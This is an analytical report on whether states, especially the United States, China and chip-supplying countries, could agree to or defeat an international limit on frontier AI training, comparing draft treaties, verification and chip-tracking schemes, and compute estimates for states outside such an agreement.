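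### What the United States and China agreed to discuss

A limit on frontier training would depend most on the United States and China. Their governments have agreed to talk, but the published results contain no limit on training, model size or computing capacity.

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis even if neither government restricted its developers.

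On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said neither country should have illusions about their differences.

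After the Shenzhen meeting in mid-November, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Other governments therefore have nothing definite to join and cannot check whether either side is keeping to the understanding.

In Geneva that same week, the United States told delegates that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but it was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty, according to Antena 3. The United States seems more comfortable discussing the subject with China than accepting multilateral rules.

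Trump opposes slowing AI development. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen he acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" but rejected any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it, according to VOA. Some members of Congress disagree, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

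Xi has called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and for AI to remain under human control. In these statements he is more favourable to international rules than Trump, but he does not propose slowing China's AI development. Beijing's 2025 plan for global AI governance also emphasised wider access to the technology and help for developing countries. China may support a larger UN role partly because it expects UN members to restrain the United States more than China.

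Under the test set out at the start, suppliers have not blocked a joint limit on training, because the two main developers have not proposed one. The Netherlands or South Korea might object to such a limit, but neither has had to decide whether to.

### Does supplying AI inputs predict refusal?

The table compares states with different stakes. The last column describes their positions in the autonomous weapons talks of October and November 2026.

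| State | Main stake | Paris declaration, 2025 | Military AI pledge, 2026 | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier models, chips, weapons | Refused | Refused | Opposed binding rules |
| China | Frontier models, minerals, weapons | Signed | Refused | Open to a protocol |
| Russia | Weapons | Did not sign | Did not sign | Blocked a mandate to negotiate |
| Britain | Weapons, AI research | Refused | Signed | Reportedly preferred a non-binding text |
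| France | Model developer below the frontier, weapons | Signed | Signed | Sought a mixed text |
| Germany | Optics, weapons | Signed | Signed | Reportedly preferred a non-binding text |
| Netherlands | Lithography | Signed | Signed | Not among the reported objectors |
| South Korea | Memory, weapons | Signed | Signed | Reportedly preferred a non-binding text |

Supplying inputs does not predict refusal in these cases. The Netherlands, which has one of the strongest chokepoints in the supply chain, signed both declarations, as did Germany and South Korea. The United States is the only major supplier that refused both, and it is also a leading developer of models and weapons.

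Developing frontier models is a slightly better predictor of refusal. Neither the United States nor China signed the military pledge, but China signed the Paris declaration. The United States also supported several AI texts before 2025, although it was already the leading developer, so that stake alone cannot explain its refusals.

In the weapons talks, an interest in developing autonomous weapons fits the pattern better. Mother Jones names the United States, Israel and Russia among the arms-producing states that opposed binding rules, and the six governments that reportedly preferred a voluntary text also have substantial arms industries. None of the seven governments that proposed treaty negotiations is a leading developer of military AI. At least one of the seven, Belgium, has a significant place in the chip supply chain because it hosts imec, an important chip research centre.

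A state's stake in military AI does not always predict its position. China develops autonomous weapons but said it was open to a protocol. For years it has defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Under a definition it proposed in 2018, a banned weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it and keep developing others. Ukraine uses AI in its drones, but it signed the military pledge and was also open to a protocol. Belarus and North Korea voted against negotiations although neither is a leading developer of military AI, perhaps out of loyalty to Russia.

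Russia is the hardest case to explain with a theory based on the supply chain. It controls no important AI input and has no leading frontier developer, yet it did more than any other state to weaken the Geneva mandate. It had a military reason to object, and the consensus rule gave it the power to weaken the text. In the General Assembly, Russia had the same objection but was one of five states that voted no, against 163 in favor. If the convention had voted by a two-thirds majority, Russia could have stayed outside a protocol but probably could not have rewritten the mandate.

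Under a consensus rule, states that supply nothing to the AI supply chain could block a limit on training. Russia could do so even if every chipmaking country agreed. But if the supplier and developer states adopted the limit among themselves, Russia's refusal would matter mainly if it could get enough chips to train a dangerous model.

The comparison is weaker evidence of how suppliers would respond to such a limit. A promise about weapons does not cost ASML or SK Hynix any sales, so their governments could sign without having to accept lost revenue. The dispute over the AI Act was a closer test for governments of countries with model developers, and two of them resisted rules that would have applied to their own companies. The Netherlands did not publicly join them, but the act did not threaten sales of lithography machines, whereas a strict cap on training would.

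France also shows that a state can resist because of the industry it hopes to have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere below the frontier, which it defines as training above 10^26 FLOP. By that definition, France had no frontier developer to protect in 2023. Governments with smaller AI industries might still oppose a training cap if it would prevent their companies from catching up.

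Lacking a frontier developer does not make governments eager to impose binding rules. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without one, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required model developers to evaluate their systems. These governments may see little point in imposing duties on companies they cannot license or tax, so the low figure does not prove that they would reject an international limit. But their support for declarations is weak evidence of what laws they would pass.

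### What signatures and stated reasons leave uncertain

A signature is weak evidence of support when it requires nothing of the signatory. The United States signed the Delhi declaration while rejecting global governance of AI. The Spanish pledge was more specific, but states still agreed to share information about their oversight arrangements only "where consistent with national security". A refusal can be more informative, particularly if it annoys allies, although a government may refuse a harmless text to please voters at home.

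Records of consensus decisions are even less informative, because they show that everyone accepted the final wording but not which governments would have blocked a stronger version. If Russia had allowed its delegates to negotiate, the United States might have had to object openly, and some of the governments that preferred a voluntary text might have joined it, though the 2026 conference cannot show how many.

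Stated reasons are also hard to verify. Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient may be sincere, but it also suits a country that uses AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Britain said it refused to sign in Paris because of weaknesses in the text, while critics suspected that it wanted to stay close to the new American administration. The prime minister's office denied this. Drafts and diplomatic records could eventually help settle such disputes, as they have for CoCom, but most of those from the AI talks are still confidential.

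## Analysis of draft agreements: how many states could defeat a limit on training

Governments have not negotiated a limit on AI training, but several researchers have drafted or analysed one. A draft specifies whose consent the limit would need and how members would treat outsiders. No government has adopted any of these texts, so they offer arguments about design but no evidence of how states would behave under them. They also come from a small group of researchers. Peter Barnett wrote *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and co-wrote the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

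### Whose consent each draft needs

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give nearly all the formal power to the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of the executive council, which would decide by consensus and could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so a French or South Korean developer would need both American and Chinese permission to train a medium-sized model. Either country could also veto challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites), including those on its own territory. The council could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which might describe the Netherlands or South Korea, but both founders would have to agree.

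The agreement would need Taiwan's cooperation, but China would hardly accept Taiwan as an equal party. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could get inspectors into TSMC's factories without settling Taiwan's status.

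*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the same training thresholds but has a very different council. It appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its authors say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the council's 15 seats, and other states would compete for the other ten. Most decisions would need only a majority, and no state would have a veto. But two-thirds of the members would have to attend, so any six could halt the council's work by staying away.

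The Netherlands or South Korea could win a seat on this council but couldn't count on keeping it. The United States and China would lose their vetoes and each have one vote in 15. They might well refuse to join on those terms, which could block the treaty before it starts.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement could start without China, because it needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Germany probably belongs on the list too, because Zeiss is the only supplier of EUV optics. The agreement would not itself cap training, but a country would need internationally certified national rules to buy advanced chips, and those rules could require approval before a large training run. Belfield thinks a registry of new chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC is Taiwanese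 and the other five are American, so two governments could start the registry.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement to cap training compute. That group includes the Netherlands and Germany but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Finke expects any outsiders to have much less ability to develop frontier AI. This may be true of those three, but together they make most of the world's advanced AI processors and memory.

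### What members would do about outsiders

Under the text by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking tools to outsiders, but could sell tracked chips to one another. In notes to the equivalent article of the public draft, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents this access as a reason to join, much like the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, although members could withdraw that option too. If tracking proved impossible, members could ban the production of all new AI chips, which would do the most harm to the states that make them.

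Members would use diplomacy and sanctions against an outsider that continued large-scale training. If these failed, the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A single member could act without the council's prior approval, and the others would agree not to retaliate. The threat is much less credible against a nuclear-armed state such as Russia. Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also enforce the limit abroad.

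Belfield relies on trade alone. He worries about a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated. Such a country would need a steady supply of new chips because older ones quickly become uncompetitive. That argument is strong against a country trying to keep up with an advancing frontier, but weaker if the members have stopped at a fixed limit, because an outsider's old chips may then be enough to overtake them.

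### Why a concentrated supply chain works both ways

Few states supply the inputs for AI chips, so Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than finding old ones, and he wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated. But the same concentration means each of those states could bar inspectors from its factories, withhold sales reports or supply tools to outsiders.

A state's refusal matters more when members are trying to supply monitored data centres than when they are trying to deny chips to an outsider. Members can deny chips by controlling one input that the outsider cannot replace. Supplying the data centres requires every input, so any state that controls a chokepoint could interrupt deliveries.

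That interruption would not defeat a cap on training, however. If Taiwan stopped delivering processors, members would have fewer chips for permitted uses such as running existing models, but they would also train less. Suppliers usually threaten to withhold their product, but this gives them little power to break a cap. A supplier would have to help someone exceed the cap, and it would normally need other suppliers to cooperate.

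The table gives a rough judgement of what would happen if one state or group refused to join a cap that the others wanted.

| Who refuses | What the cap would lose | Could the others manage without its consent? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developers, most chip designs and the largest stock of AI chips | No |
| China | The other main developers and a separate chip industry | No, except for a short pause |
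| Taiwan | Inspection of nearly all leading processor production | No quick replacement, but Washington has strong leverage, and American chip designers could report sales |
| Netherlands, Germany or Japan | Control of one essential tool or component | Probably, if the other toolmakers cooperated |
| South Korea | Tracking of much of the high-bandwidth memory | Probably, through pressure from Washington and control of processors |
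| Gulf states, Malaysia or Singapore | Inspection of existing data centres | Other countries could host new centres, but chips already there would remain a problem |
| Russia | Little, unless it obtained many chips | Yes, though force would be very dangerous |

The United States and China appear to be the only states that could single-handedly defeat a limit on training by refusing it. Several supplier states refusing together could also defeat it, especially if they included Taiwan and the countries that make the tools its chip factories need.

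Suppliers would have good reasons to object to the draft by Scher and colleagues. Sales of tools for making AI chips would need the council's consent even between members, because the tools last for years and a buyer might later leave the agreement. ASML could therefore need Beijing's approval to sell these tools to Taiwan or South Korea, its two largest markets. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The Dutch government has objected strongly to American authority over ASML's sales to China, and the draft would give two foreign governments authority over the company's sales almost everywhere.

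### What an outsider could do with the chips it already has

Control over new chips does nothing about old ones. Suppose a country outside the agreement owns 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and can buy no more. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If 40% of that capacity does useful work, together they deliver about 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. Dividing the size of a training run by this rate gives its length:

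10^24 / (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

Scher and colleagues put the first figure at 1.2 days because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. On either estimate, the country could exceed their limit before other governments had time to agree on a response.

A country with 10,000 chips could break the limit, but it could not soon catch up with the frontier through computing power alone. Belfield put the largest training runs of 2024 at 10^26 FLOP. If training compute has since doubled every five months, as Sim and colleagues estimate, the largest runs two years later would be about 28 times bigger, and 10,000 chips would need about 22 years to match one.

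Better algorithms would shorten this time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table uses the lowest estimate. It starts with a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train and assumes the outsider can use each year's improvements.

| Years of progress | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
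|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 290 days | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 96 days | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 days | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11 days | 1,100 |

At the highest estimate, the same training would take about five days after one year and about two hours after two years. It would be surprising if progress continued that fast, but even at the lowest estimate, progress would more than make up for chips wearing out. If half the chips failed within three years, the remaining 5,000 could still finish the training in about three weeks.

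The cluster sizes in the last column also affect whether anyone would notice a training run. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, for instance from its power supply and heat. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. On these figures, three years of progress would shrink the cluster needed for a 100-day run from a size that agencies could probably find to one they might miss.

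The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose would slow this progress if they worked. But a state outside the agreement could do its own research, and members could not easily stop their researchers from moving there.

Some countries without a chokepoint could become important outsiders. Washington has approved 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. With those chips, either company could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 83 days at the same rate of use, even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100. Either government could refuse to have its chips inspected, though neither could stop others from making chips. American security conditions on the sales would make that refusal harder to carry out secretly, though perhaps not openly.

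#### Smuggled and scattered chips

Smuggled chips are harder to count. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A year earlier, Belfield had considered smuggling relatively small and insignificant. Even 100,000 H100s, if gathered in one place, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

An owner would still have to bring the chips together in a data centre or train a model across many sites. The draft allows sets of up to 16 H100s to remain unmonitored. A group could split 10,000 chips among 625 sites of that size and exceed the limit if it learned to train across them efficiently. The draft forbids connecting such sites, but inspectors would first have to find them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but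 acknowledges that a competent adversary might hide such traffic.

### How the number of potential spoilers could grow

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Three of them directly affect how many states could defeat a limit.

As hardware spreads, more countries would have enough chips to defeat a limit on training. Some governments might stockpile chips because they expected a ban, so a slow public negotiation could make the ban harder to achieve. Barnett thinks diplomatic pressure, sanctions or the threat of force could deal with a few states that refused to comply. If those states held enough untracked chips, however, tracking would no longer be feasible. He recommends giving smaller buyers access through large cloud companies instead of selling them chips. This would help inspectors but leave those buyers dependent on mostly American companies.

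A state that refused inspection could defeat a limit even if it had nothing to hide, because its rivals could not tell and might resume training as a precaution. The problem is worst at military data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He also suggests using satellite images, power data and sales records to monitor places that inspectors cannot enter. He classes refusal as reversible because a government can change its mind, whereas hidden hardware is hard to recover.

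Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, which assumes that each could bring its allies along. Barnett thinks this would become harder in a more multipolar world, where more countries developed frontier AI or fewer aligned with either power. The Dutch dispute over ASML suggests that even a close US ally would bargain hard. But that dispute concerned a restriction on China, so it is weaker evidence about what the Dutch would do if China also supported the measure.

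A limit could also come too late, no matter how many states supported it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, its owner could not prove that it had deleted every copy. A single release could then matter more than a chip supplier's refusal.

### What would make states join and stay

Finke argues that governments would more readily accept a limit if they could see a way out of it. He considers it most important that members relax the limit when the risks have really fallen. He ranks sovereignty second, ahead of ease of verification and precedent. A government that an agreement leaves with too little control may decline to sign or later break its commitments. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

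His proposed agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Every member would have to accept the conditions, unless the members had agreed to let a smaller group decide. If they failed to agree on conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A state that wanted the limit to end could therefore reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, which has no end date, the restrictions continue unless the council agrees to relax them.

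The two papers also differ on leaving early.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that endanger the country's supreme interests |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| What a leaving state must do | Give notice | Give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

Finke bases his notice period on an outsider that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume training before the outsider was ready. Suppliers therefore have an indirect way to end the agreement, since one large sale to an outsider could lead several members to leave.

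The calculation also depends on Finke's assumption of a high limit, close to what a single large American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, an outsider with 10,000 working chips could reach it in three days of training without any new construction, so four months' notice would be far too long.

Scher and colleagues propose exit terms meant to stop a country from building up capacity as a member and then leaving with it. Under these terms, however, South Korea would have to surrender or disable the equipment in its most valuable factories if it left. A government that could not leave without such losses has a strong reason not to join, unless it expects the same losses outside the agreement. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no capable outsider existed, so he too makes members' freedom depend on the threat from outsiders.

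### Objections and the authors' replies

#### China would cheat

Some critics expect China to sign and then train in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that each side would suspect the other, so the agreement should not rely on trust. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would check compliance themselves, with full access to the agreement's data. Inspectors would compare sales records with declared chips, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The two governments could also install switches that let each disable the other's chips.

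These measures would probably make it hard to hide a very large project, but they would be less effective against small ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which agencies might not find, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilization. China could also veto a challenge inspection of the site, leaving the United States to rely on its own evidence and decide whether to act alone. The United States would have the same opportunities to cheat, and it would have many more legal chips to hide a prohibited run among.

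Scher and colleagues suggest that cooperation start with smaller steps, namely joint declarations, communication channels and shared information. The US–China dialogue announced in September 2026 includes some of these. Neither government has agreed to the later stages, in which inspectors would enter data centres.

#### The chip states would form a cartel

Belfield acknowledges that his plan resembles the NPT, which critics call unfair because it allows only some states to hold a dangerous capability. He says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the rules. But he notes that export controls already deny chips to some states, and his agreement would give those states a way to qualify. It would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so ordinary computing would continue.

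This reply has become weaker for the Gulf states since he wrote it in 2024. They have obtained large numbers of advanced chips through deals with Washington, without certification by any international agency, so they could lose from his agreement. It remains a reasonable answer for a country that cannot buy chips at all, though much would depend on whether the certifying agency was independent of the companies and governments that profit from the sales.

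#### Middle powers would be ignored

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, most members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. They respond to this objection by saying that the council could expand, invite other states to its discussions and hold a review conference every three years. The 15-seat council in the public draft, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the objection better but would be harder for the two main powers to accept.

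Scher and colleagues mention another option, not included in their draft, that could give middle powers a larger role. The United States and China could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The host countries would hold something both powers valued, but they could also become targets in a crisis.

Supplier states would have the most influence before they sign. After joining, they could not stop the council from changing the rules, and they would lose much of their chip industry if they left. The Netherlands or South Korea would therefore do best to join only if it is given a council seat or a veto over rules on its own exports.
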